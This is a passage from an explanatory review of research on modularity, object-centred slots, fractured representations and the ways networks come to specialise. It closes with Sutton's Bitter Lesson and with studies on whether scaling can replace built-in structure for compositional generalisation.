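Factorised codes also have trouble with scenes containing several objects, because a sum of features does not record which feature belongs to which object. Object-centred models avoid this by giving each object its own vector, called a slot.

The best-known method, Slot Attention, divides the image among the slots in several rounds. In each round, it scores every pairing of a slot with a small patch of the image, then converts each patch's scores into shares using the same formula as the router in a mixture of experts. If a patch of a red ball scores 3 for slot A and 1 for slot B, slot A receives 88% of the patch and slot B receives 12%. The method then updates each slot with a weighted average of its patches. Because the shares of each patch must add up to one, the slots compete, and ideally each ends up with a single object. A decoder learns to rebuild the image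 from the slots, so nobody has to label the objects. The slots are specialised representations and not modules because they all use the same parameters.

Researchers hoped that such representations would transfer to unfamiliar scenes, and Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied whether they do in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cite that paper among several that link object-centred learning to better generalisation, but they consider the evidence limited. They also found little evidence that object-centred learning reduces the number of examples a learner needs. They argue that most of the field had measured only how well its models separated objects.

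General segmentation models now do that job better. These models learn to outline objects of any kind, usually from large sets of images with outlines already marked. Rubinstein and colleagues compared two of them, HQES and SAM, with slot-based models on synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 realistic objects. On one measure, the overlap between each true object and its best-matching outline, the best slot-based model scored 29.9 out of 100, even after training on similar scenes. HQES scored 63.8 and SAM scored 69.7 without training on those scenes. HQES had learned from only about 151,000 images.

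The researchers then used the outlines to help CLIP classify images with misleading backgrounds. They cut out each object, placed it on a grey background and classified it separately. One version of the system used the correct answer to choose which object to classify. This would be impossible in practice, but it isolates the effect of the outlines. The other version chose the object about which a group of classifiers was most certain.

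| Input to the classifier | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.6% | 91.9% |
| Slot outlines, object chosen using the answer | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| HQES outlines, object chosen using the answer | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| Slot outlines, object chosen automatically | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| HQES outlines, object chosen automatically | 86.8% | 88.6% |

Both datasets contain objects on misleading backgrounds, and the Waterbirds figures are for the group of images on which each system did worst. Good outlines clearly helped when the system chose the right object. But separating the objects did not identify the relevant one, and with automatic choice, accuracy on ImageNet-9 was lower than for the whole image.

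Removing the background also did not fully close the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. On a set of animal photographs, CLIP was 15.0 percentage points more accurate when the animals appeared in typical surroundings. With HQES outlines and grey backgrounds, the gap was still 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the photographs with unusual surroundings were harder in other ways.

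These results weaken the case for training slots just to separate objects, but they do not show that object-centred representations are unnecessary. The segmentation system still gives each object its own representation. It gets the boundaries from a separately trained model and applies them to the image before encoding it. The experiments also tested resistance to misleading backgrounds, which is different from recognising new combinations of an object's own features.

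### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can have a poor internal representation even if its outputs are perfect. Their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split one concept into several disconnected mechanisms (fracture) and to let mechanisms that should be independent affect one another (entanglement). Ideally, a network would have a unified, factored representation, with one reusable mechanism for each capability.

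The main example is a small network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel produces the full picture. Because each internal unit also has a value at every pixel, researchers can display that unit's entire behaviour as an image.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by choosing which ones to mutate or combine. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network. They then gave a copy of the architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which resulted in a picture that looked identical to the original.

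The networks differed greatly in their internal representations. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves of the picture became symmetrical only at the final layer, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink while leaving the rest of the skull mostly intact. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry, so the network had evidently learned the two sides separately. The researchers chose which examples to show, but they reported that these were representative and released the full set. They found similar differences in two other pictures.

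This could matter for later learning because training works by changing weights. If small changes preserve the skull's structure, further training can adjust the mouth without relearning the face. Fracture would also limit how widely a network can apply what it learns. If it had one mechanism for arithmetic in physics and another for arithmetic in calculus, a better method learned in calculus would not carry over to physics. However, varying the weights gives only indirect evidence for this, because it shows what nearby networks would draw, not how quickly either network would learn a new picture.

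Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning may explain the difference. In Picbreeder, symmetrical patterns appeared first, then face-like ones, and finally the skull, so later features could build on earlier ones. The other network was trained directly on the finished picture. An earlier study of Picbreeder supports this view. When researchers used evolution without human guidance to reproduce a chosen picture, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. The goal-directed search therefore seems to have mattered more than gradient descent.

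These results may not carry over to larger models, because the networks are very small and each draws a single picture. Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain. The skull network was trained on every pixel, so there were no new cases where a shared mechanism for both sides would have helped. A language model trains on enormous numbers of related examples and may be more likely to develop shared mechanisms. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing it by training one network on many skulls.

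They also offer some evidence from larger models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests it did not use the same procedure for both. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake but, as with the skull, the outputs alone do not show whether it had developed a single procedure or had just learned to handle more cases.

Researchers therefore need internal measurements that also predict performance. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose one for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It measures how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one component of the input changes. They prove that a higher score places a tighter limit on the extra error caused by new combinations of components. This result connects internal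 organisation to generalisation, which a picture of a skull cannot do, but it does not directly test the claim about fracture.

### Separate modules against invariant representations

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023), Mason, Sasaki and colleagues compared modules directly with a specialised representation. They trained networks to recognise clean images and images altered by one of six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on images altered by 160 sequences of two to six corruptions, such as blur followed by inversion. The images came from three datasets, one each of handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces.

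The researchers compared three systems. The first was an ordinary monolithic network that learned to classify all the training images. The second was a monolithic network with an additional objective that encouraged invariance, by making representations of the same image under different corruptions more similar and those of different images less similar. For the third, a modular system, the researchers trained a network on clean images and froze its weights. They then added a module for each corruption, which learned to turn the representation of a corrupted image into that of the clean one. When an image had several corruptions, the system applied the matching modules in turn.

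All three systems did very well on single corruptions. The two monolithic ones were also far above chance on pairs, but rarely beat chance on sequences of five or six. Encouraging invariance helped only slightly. In the main results, the modular system had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of corruptions on faces, where the invariant network was slightly ahead.

To find out why invariance helped so little, Mason and colleagues measured it in individual units. They took the category to which a unit responded most strongly and compared its activity under different corruptions:

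invariance to single corruptions = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

One unit had an activity of 1.000 for clean images, 0.998 for low contrast and 0.955 for blur, which gives an invariance score of 0.955 for single corruptions. When an image had both low contrast and blur, the unit's activity fell to 0.638. Compared with the closest single-corruption activity, 0.955, this gives an invariance to the combination of only 1 − (0.955 − 0.638) = 0.683. Accuracy on combinations was predicted by invariance to the combinations themselves, but generally not by invariance to single corruptions. The training objective could not reliably produce invariance to combinations.

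The title's claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Unlike the monolithic networks, the modular system was given the corruptions present in each test image. Its modules were also trained with a version of the same invariance objective, applied to one corruption at a time. The experiment therefore compared two ways of pursuing invariance, one with extra information about the task. The invariance objective also increased measured invariance only slightly, so the results provide little evidence about networks with stronger built-in invariance.

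The modular results were also unstable. Mason and colleagues trained every system from three random starting points but based their main results on the one they considered most instructive. From another starting point, the modular system did substantially worse on faces. Most of this variation came from where the training procedure placed the modules in the network. Positions that worked equally well on single corruptions could perform very differently on combinations. Another set of modules, meant to clean the image itself before classification, did relatively poorly on two or three corruptions but often beat all the other systems on longer sequences.

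The later study by Camposampiero and colleagues avoids one of these problems, though it is not a replication. Its networks had to name several features of an image, such as shape, size and colour. All received the same images and labels, and none had extra information during the test. The monolithic network used the same weights for all features. The fully separate version had a complete network for each feature. An intermediate design, which the researchers call an attribute invariant network, gave each feature its own first layer and final classifier but shared the layers in between.

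The table gives the percentage of new combinations for which each network named every feature correctly, on four of the six datasets.

| Dataset | Monolithic | Partly separate | Fully separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (photographed objects) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (simple 3D scenes) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

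Separation helped on all four, but the fully separate networks had 300% to 600% more parameters than the monolithic one, so size may explain some of their advantage. Size is a less plausible explanation for the partly separate networks, which had only 6% to 16% more parameters. Across all six datasets, they were on average 23.4 points more accurate than the monolithic network.

This design uses modules to obtain invariance, meaning that the predicted shape should not change when only the colour does. Shape has its own first layer, so errors in naming the colour cannot alter that layer during training. But each first layer still receives the whole image, so the layer for shape could use colour as a clue, just as the modules of Jarvis and colleagues could use irrelevant markers. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither form of separation guarantees independence, and even the fully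 separate networks made many errors.

Whether modules help may also depend on the representation they work with. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* compared a modular network with a single network on tasks learned one after another. The two performed similarly when their representations were high-dimensional and changed little in training. With lower-dimensional representations, the modular network organised its tasks more clearly, using overlapping parts of the space for similar tasks and separate parts for dissimilar ones.

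## When networks specialise without being told to

In most of the experiments so far, the designer decided what the modules were. But networks sometimes divide their work without built-in modules, as MAC did in three of its runs on SQOOP. If researchers knew what causes this, they could encourage it in tasks whose structure nobody knows in advance. They first looked for causes in simulated evolution.

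### Changing goals and costly connections

Many biological networks, including brains, consist of densely connected clusters with few connections between them. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed that such modules evolve when an organism's goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. Suppose the goal alternates between detecting objects on both sides of an image and detecting an object on either side. Both goals require detecting objects on the left and on the right, so a network with a separate detector for each side has to change only the part that combines them. In their simulations, changing goals produced modular networks that adapted quickly, while a fixed goal produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly. They suggested that repeated changes lead a population towards networks that suit one goal and are only a few changes away from networks that suit the other.

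Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later described the process with a model simple enough to solve exactly, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and not in every type of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this way.

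In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a simpler explanation. An animal uses resources to build connections, maintain them and send signals along them, so natural selection should favour networks with fewer or shorter connections, and modules might arise as a side effect. The researchers evolved small networks that received an eight-pixel image and had to report whether there was an object on both the left and the right. They selected some populations for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and a smaller sum of squared connection lengths.

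Q measures structural modularity by comparing the share of connections inside modules with the share that random wiring would produce. A value of 0 means no more clustering than chance. The first three rows of the table give results after 25,000 generations with an unchanging goal. The last two rows come from further trials in which perfectly accurate networks had to adapt to a new goal.

| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
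|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Networks can be perfectly accurate at many levels of modularity, so selection for accuracy alone does not favour modular ones. But the accurate networks with the lowest connection cost are modular. The faster adaptation is harder to interpret, because the connection cost still applied after the goal changed. The inherited modules and the continuing cost may both have helped.

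Q also rose, though by less, when the task was to detect whether any four pixels were on. That task requires information from all eight inputs and has no separate left and right parts. A connection cost can therefore produce clusters even when the task can't be divided, so a high Q does not show that a network's clusters match parts of its task.

### Do ordinary networks reuse what they learn?

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional specialisation directly. They froze a trained network's weights and gave each weight a switch that could keep or remove it. They then trained this set of switches, called a mask, on one part of the original task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The remaining weights formed a subnetwork that was sufficient for that part.

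In one experiment, which closely resembled the arithmetic task, a network received two numbers and a code for either addition or multiplication, and had to return the last two digits of the answer. The subnetworks for the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. When Csordás and colleagues kept only the addition weights of a feedforward network, it tended to add the numbers even when the code was for multiplication. The network had specialised to some degree, but they doubt that the separation was enough to prevent interference.

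Another experiment tested whether networks would reuse one procedure for two identical tasks, and found that both networks in effect learned addition twice. The task was to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and return a + b and c + d. A single procedure for addition would have been enough. The feedforward network could not have used the same weights for both sums at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time. They then removed all the weights needed for a + b and tested what was left. Accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on c + d was still 94%. In a recurrent network, which could have done the sums one after the other, accuracy was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d.

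Whether two computations shared weights thus depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether they were the same computation. This resembles the fracture that Kumar and colleagues later described, and it limits how widely the network's knowledge applies in the same way. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both transform information and send it to the right place.

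Specialisation can even work against generalisation. On SCAN, a test based on simple text commands, networks came to rely on dedicated weights for particular combinations of commands, which means they had not learned the general rules that governed all the combinations.

### Dividing the connections does not divide the work

A designer might hope to divide a network's connections into modules and let training give each module its own function. Mittal and colleagues had found that built-in modules often fail to match the rules of a task, but their modules depended on a learned division of the inputs. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) avoided this by giving each of two modules its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module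 could therefore recognise its own digit and signal to the other only whether that digit was odd or even.

The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. Because each module was densely connected internally, its structural modularity followed from p:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the modules become separate. When a tenth of the possible connections between the modules exist, Q is 0.41.

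Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from a module's activity, measured the effect of ablating a module, and checked how similar the module's activity remained when only one of the digits changed. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used larger modules of 100 units each. In that version, two of the three measures did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remained in each direction.

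Modules specialised more when resources were scarce. When both modules received both digits, for instance, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits alone. Separate inputs also increased specialisation. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then gave information about the other.

Specialisation also changed while the network was working. In modules with many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate, so a single score for the whole network can be misleading. The networks were small, and the researchers looked for specialisation only in the two modules they had defined, so their measures could have missed a specialised group of units that spanned both.

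### Which combinations of values occur

Specialisation can also depend on the training data. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out when each unit in a network will encode a single variable. They assume that a unit's activity, like a neuron's firing rate, cannot be negative. They also assume that the network minimises its energy use, which grows with the squares of the activities and weights, while preserving enough information to reconstruct every variable exactly.

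Suppose that a network encodes an animal's position with two coordinates, x from west to east and y from south to north, both running from −1 to 1. It could use two separate units with activities x + 1 and y + 1, where the added constants keep the activities from becoming negative. It could instead use two mixed units:

(x + y)/√2 + c and (x − y)/√2 + c

Both codes contain the same information, and their weights have the same total energy. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and average zero, the codes differ in energy only because of the squares of their constants. For the separate units, these squares add up to 1² + 1² = 2.

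In a square room, the animal can reach the south-west corner, where x + y is −2. The constant c must therefore be √2, which gives the mixed units a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. The separate code has a lower penalty. In a plus-shaped maze, where two corridors cross at the centre, the animal can be far west or far south but not both, so x + y never falls below −1. The constant can then be 1/√2, which reduces the mixed units' penalty to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The most efficient code therefore separates the coordinates in the room but mixes them in the maze, even if the coordinates are uncorrelated in both environments.

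Earlier theory had shown that statistically independent variables favour separate units. Dorrell and colleagues prove that correlated variables do too if their extreme values occur together. The exact condition depends on both the range of combinations that occur and the correlations between the variables. In one example, removing a single data point switched the best code from separate to mixed.

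The proof covers linear networks, but nonlinear ones behaved similarly. One network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Removing extreme combinations of these two variables from the training data made its units increasingly mix them, while larger changes elsewhere in the data did not. The units separated the variables only if the researchers penalised energy use and kept activities from becoming negative.

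This could hinder compositional generalisation. If a training set leaves out combinations of extreme values, it also removes the cases that make a separate code efficient. A network under these pressures may therefore mix variables just when keeping them apart would help with the missing combinations. Under the theorem, even a combination that occurs only once can affect which code is best, but when Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, very improbable combinations no longer affected the best code.

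### When the right answer depends on context

Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied how the form of the input affects specialisation. One of their examples is shopping for fruit. A shopper should choose a ripe banana to eat now, but a less ripe one to eat later in the week. A readout that only adds up evidence about ripeness and context cannot get both cases right, because ripeness has to count for the banana in one context and against it in the other.

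A network can solve this by activating some units only in the "now" context and others only in the "later" context. Johnston and Fusi call this explicit modularity. In implicit modularity, the same units are active in both contexts, but their combined activity varies along separate directions. An unstructured code mixes all the features without giving context a special role. Any of the three codes can support the task.

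Johnston and Fusi trained networks without built-in modules and varied how the input encoded the features. When each feature had its own direction, as in a factorised representation, explicit modules emerged whether the network learned one task or ten in each context. When input units instead responded to particular combinations of features, such as green squares, explicit modules did not emerge. Networks that learned many tasks from this input developed implicit modules, while those that learned few remained unstructured. A specialised representation at the input can determine whether modules form further inside the network. Johnston and Fusi kept this conclusion in a newer version of the work, *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026).

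The number of tasks matters because each one rules out some alternatives to dividing the fruit by context. With a single task, the network might divide the fruit by size and still be able to give every answer. Dividing by context works for every task, but other divisions become less likely to work as tasks are added.

Modules sped up learning when a new context was related to familiar ones, but the unstructured networks learned unrelated contexts faster.

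### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found another cause of specialisation in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, and the layers were not divided into modules. Each output was a different nonlinear function of just one input, so the task was naturally suited to four separate channels, but a network could also solve it by mixing the inputs in early layers and unmixing them later. Far more solutions are of this mixed kind, and ordinary training found one of them.

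The researchers then added random noise to the activity h of each unit during training. The variance of the noise was

σ² × |h|^α

If α is 0, the noise has the same typical size in every unit. If α is 1, the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the unit's activity, as it does in some real neurons. If α is 2, the typical size of the noise is a fixed percentage of the activity. Four separate channels emerged when α was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0. Stronger noise produced clearer modules but also larger errors, even in tests without noise.

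Mixing can make such noise more harmful. Suppose an output needs the value of x₁, which is 1, and x₂ is 2. One network reads x₁ from a unit with an activity of 1. Another computes x₁ + x₂ in one unit and subtracts x₂ using a second, so these units have activities of 3 and 2. Both networks get the right answer without noise. If the noise in each unit is typically 10% of its activity, the first network has a typical error of 0.1 and the second √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36. Some mixtures avoid this extra error in a purely linear network, and the linear network that the researchers trained with α = 2 did not form modules, so the main result depended on the nonlinear units.

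Noise also slows training, so Qian and colleagues calculated its average effect and turned it into an ordinary penalty. For a single layer, the noise adds an expected error of

σ² × Σ w²|h|^α

where w is the weight of a connection and h is the activity of the unit it comes from. The sum covers every connection. Setting α to 2 and adding up the layers gives what they call the weighted-activity regulariser. A connection with a weight of 2 from a unit with an activity of 3 adds 4 × 9 = 36 to the sum, while a connection from a silent unit adds nothing.

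With this penalty, the four modules emerged without any noise. A penalty on activity alone, similar to the energy penalty in Dorrell and colleagues' theory, also produced modules but left some units permanently silent. The weighted penalty avoided this because it penalises units with weak outgoing connections only lightly. It worked less well with units whose activity levels off for large inputs.

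The regulariser still allowed mixing where the task required it. In one version, two of the functions needed a combination of two inputs. The network mixed those inputs in the first layer and kept four separate channels after that. When the mixing had to come at the end, it happened only in the last layer.

### How much data it takes to find the modules

The modules appeared only when the network had enough training examples, and the number required grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To discover that an output does not depend on a certain input, a flexible learner needs several examples that lie close together in the whole input space. If covering the range of one input takes m points, the number of examples needed for D inputs is roughly proportional to

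D × mᴰ

With m = 10, this is 200 for two inputs and 40,000 for four. A learner that already knew the division would need only about ten examples, because each one would provide information about all four functions. According to the theorem of Boopathy and colleagues, a learner with the right modules needs far fewer examples. The results of Qian and colleagues suggest that finding those modules may take so many examples that much of this reduction is lost.

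They therefore also tested networks with the division built in. As described earlier, modules in such a network learned the parts of a bell-shaped target. The training data covered only the two quadrants of a circle in which x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the network had to predict the other two. The modular network was almost as accurate in the new quadrants as in the training quadrants. A fully connected network was much less accurate there. A network with the same narrow middle but a fully connected first layer was also much less accurate, so the narrow middle alone did not explain the modular network's accuracy.

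Even so, about two or three in 20 modular networks learned a different solution. Their modules gave positive values for positive inputs and negative values for negative ones, and later layers ignored the sign of the sum. This fits the training quadrants perfectly, but for inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 the two values can cancel, and the network then returns 1 instead of the correct 0.37 or so. The researchers averaged only the middle half of the results, so these failures did not dominate the average. Separate modules narrowed the range of possible generalisations but did not determine which one the network would learn.

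### Testing the case for ordinary regularisation

Penalties on weights help networks generalise, connection costs make networks modular, and modular networks adapt well to related problems. One conjecture that would connect these findings is that ordinary regularisation helps networks generalise by making them modular.

The first step fails for L2 regularisation, one of the most common penalties, which adds up the squares of the weights and is closely related to weight decay. Qian and colleagues show that in a network with one hidden layer it has the same effect as noise of equal size in every unit, and it produced no modules in their deep network either. This is because the sum of squares is the same for separate channels and a rotated mixture of them. If two units carry x₁ and x₂ separately, their input weights are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the squares add up to 2. If the units carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2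 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, each of the four squares is 0.5, so they also add up to 2.

L1 regularisation adds up the sizes of the weights without squaring them. In the same example it gives 2 for the separate channels and about 2.83 for the mixture, so it favours fewer connections. But in a simple linear network, Qian and colleagues found that L1 produced sparse connections without grouping the units into modules. In their deep network, L1 removed so many connections that their measure of modularity became unstable, so their evidence against L1 is weaker than their evidence against L2.

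A later study was more favourable to L1. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two numbers. (This is Long Qian, not the Daoyuan Qian who led the work on noise.) They switched off weights one at a time to find which mattered for each calculation, then tested subnetworks containing only the most important ones.

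With a strong L1 penalty, these subnetworks were small and kept nearly all their accuracy on their own calculation, but were less accurate on the others. An L2 penalty of the same nominal strength left them larger, less accurate and less specialised. Specialisation under L1 was strongest in the deepest layer, while earlier layers were mostly shared.

These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a weight can matter for only one calculation without belonging to a separate cluster of connections. Shi and colleagues' network also had separate outputs for the five calculations, which may have encouraged specialisation in the deeper layers, since the location of outputs affected weight sharing in Csordás and colleagues' experiments. Shi and colleagues could also rebuild a(a + b) without retraining by joining subnetworks along a different route, but this did not test a new combination because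 the original network had already learned that calculation.

Dropout fits the explanation better. It switches units off at random during training, which removes more activity from a strongly active unit than from a weakly active one. This resembles noise with α = 2, and a dropout rate of 5% did produce modules in Qian and colleagues' network.

The evidence that modularity improves generalisation is also limited. The networks that predicted the unseen quadrants were built with modules, and weight decay was their only regulariser. The networks that formed modules through the weighted-activity penalty needed dense training data, and the advantage Qian and colleagues demonstrated was better resistance to noise. Clune and colleagues' networks adapted faster to a new goal, but that goal used the same two subproblems. None of these experiments shows an ordinary weight penalty producing modules that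 then improve performance on new cases, so if weight decay helps a network generalise, it may do so in some other way.

### What follows for brains

Much of this research aims to explain brains as well as artificial networks. The most direct lesson comes from Béna and Goodman's results, which show that clusters of connections in a connectome (a map of the connections between neurons) are not enough to establish that each cluster has its own job.

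Dorrell and colleagues offer an explanation for two seemingly conflicting experiments on grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. In one experiment the firing pattern warped towards rewards, while in the other it rotated but still encoded only position. The first experiment kept reward locations fixed during each day, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the second, the animals also spent time searching for randomly placed rewards, which made every combination possible. In simulations, a network kept position and reward separate unless the rewards were fixed in every environment.

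This matches the theory's prediction about range, but the theory was designed partly to explain such existing results, and Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that it needs experimental validation. They also warn that some neurons may look more mixed than they are. If an animal tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, but a researcher knows about only two, a neuron that responds only to the third can seem to respond to a mixture of the other two.

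Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution discovers useful divisions over a very long time, and that early development builds them into each brain before later learning begins. An individual animal would then avoid the exponential difficulty of finding them itself. Development need not follow a detailed genetic plan. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes peak selection, a mathematical model from Fiete's team in which modules emerge without strict genetic instructions. But the artificial networks in the noise study did not evolve or develop this way, so the study does not test the suggestion about evolution.

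The simulations also don't show which pressure shaped real brains. Changing goals, penalties on connections, limited energy and noise can all produce some form of modularity, and Clune and colleagues think several causes probably act together. The causes are uncertain in language models too. Researchers have found task-specific groups of neurons in these models, but *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) notes that they had studied these groups only after training.

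## Whether more data and larger models replace built-in structure

A network without built-in modules can sometimes find a useful division by itself, but in experiments by Qian and colleagues, the number of examples it needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Datasets and computing power have also grown enormously, and if that continues, designers may have little reason to build in structure that a large general-purpose network could learn.

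### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument for general learners. It draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods which can exploit more computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later, when programs added learning from self-play to search. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

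In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helps at first each time, then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from researchers who scaled up search and learning. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method tuned to today's computers soon has to compete with methods that can use far more computation. Sutton lists space, objects and symmetries among the things that designers should not build in.

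Transformers have since become the standard architecture in language, vision and robotics. Molecular modelling was slower to adopt them, partly because data were scarce and partly because researchers already knew much of the physics. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025) tested whether models still needed that knowledge built in. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms from little more than the atoms' types and coordinates. Specialised models for this task usually let each atom interact only with neighbours within a fixed radius, but these transformers had no such rule.

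Transformers learned patterns similar to the structure that designers build into other networks. A transformer's attention scores measure how strongly it uses one atom to update its representation of another. These scores fell with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later ones, which resembles how electrostatic forces and energies decline. In the early layers, they dropped off at about the cutoff radius that designers usually choose by hand. A transformer with a billion parameters was also competitive, on some measures of accuracy, with eSEN, a network with built-in rotational symmetry, when both had the same training data and computing budget.

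This is the strongest case for general learners, because prior knowledge from physics is unusually reliable and the transformer still did well without it. The attention scores are weaker evidence than the accuracy, since their resemblance to electrostatics does not prove that the network calculates energies that way.

### The price of leaving structure out

The counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues applies to general learners, so these learners also need an inductive bias. Sutton acknowledges such a bias in his own account of vision when he writes that modern networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", since convolution is a built-in symmetry.

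Transformers also have biases. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as a different bias from passing messages between neighbouring atoms. Attention captures long-range forces more naturally but may need more examples when a model trains from scratch on limited data.

Creed and colleagues also describe a reply to Sutton known as the "Bittersweet Lesson". In physics, symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the world (rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, for example), whereas a chess expert's rules of thumb may be incomplete or wrong. This distinction explains why some of Sutton's historical examples may not apply to physics, but it does not settle the disagreement, because a learner might discover even a true symmetry with fewer resources than a designer needs to build it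 in. The relevant comparison is between the examples and computation that a general learner needs to find the structure and the extra computation and engineering that a specialised learner requires.

### Scaling up the number of tasks

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug measured part of what a network needs in place of built-in structure. They used the same kind of modular teacher as Schug and colleagues, but their student was an ordinary fully connected network that received an input and a description of the task. There are 560 possible combinations of modules if each task uses 3 of 16, and 8,008 if each uses 6. They kept some combinations out of training and tested the student on those.

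Adding modules, letting each task combine more of them, and holding out a smaller share of tasks all increased the number of training tasks. Given enough data, these changes improved the student's performance on new combinations, as did making the student wider and deeper. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The same pattern held in a second family of tasks, in which a network learned how to act in a grid world under different mixtures of rewards.

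Redhardt and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why larger networks did not memorise the training tasks. Memorising every combination takes exponentially many units, but they prove that an ordinary network can approximate the teacher with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The general solution therefore becomes more compact relative to memorisation as the number of modules increases. The proof does not establish that training will find this solution.

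The form of the task description made surprisingly little difference. The table shows R² scores for 16 modules combined in threes. Its middle columns show how well a linear decoder could recover the mixture of modules, first from the description and then from the student's third hidden layer.

| Task description | Mixture decoded from description | Mixture decoded from hidden layer | Performance on new combinations |
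|---|---|---|---|
| The mixing values themselves | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Values scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, a linear decoder did worse than guessing the average when it was given the description, but it could recover the mixture almost fully from the student's third layer. Across networks of different sizes, those that made the mixture easier to decode also did better on new combinations. Some unsuccessful networks received the mixing values directly but lost them in deeper layers, so a factorised input was not enough, as in the experiments of Montero and colleagues. In four image generators, the decodability of the requested concepts similarly correlated with success in drawing them together. These correlations do not establish that decodability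 causes success.

Scaling worked only when the training tasks included every module and linked them all, the conditions Schug and colleagues had identified. It was harmful for a few modules to be rare, but not for a few to be especially common. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks.

### More images or more combinations

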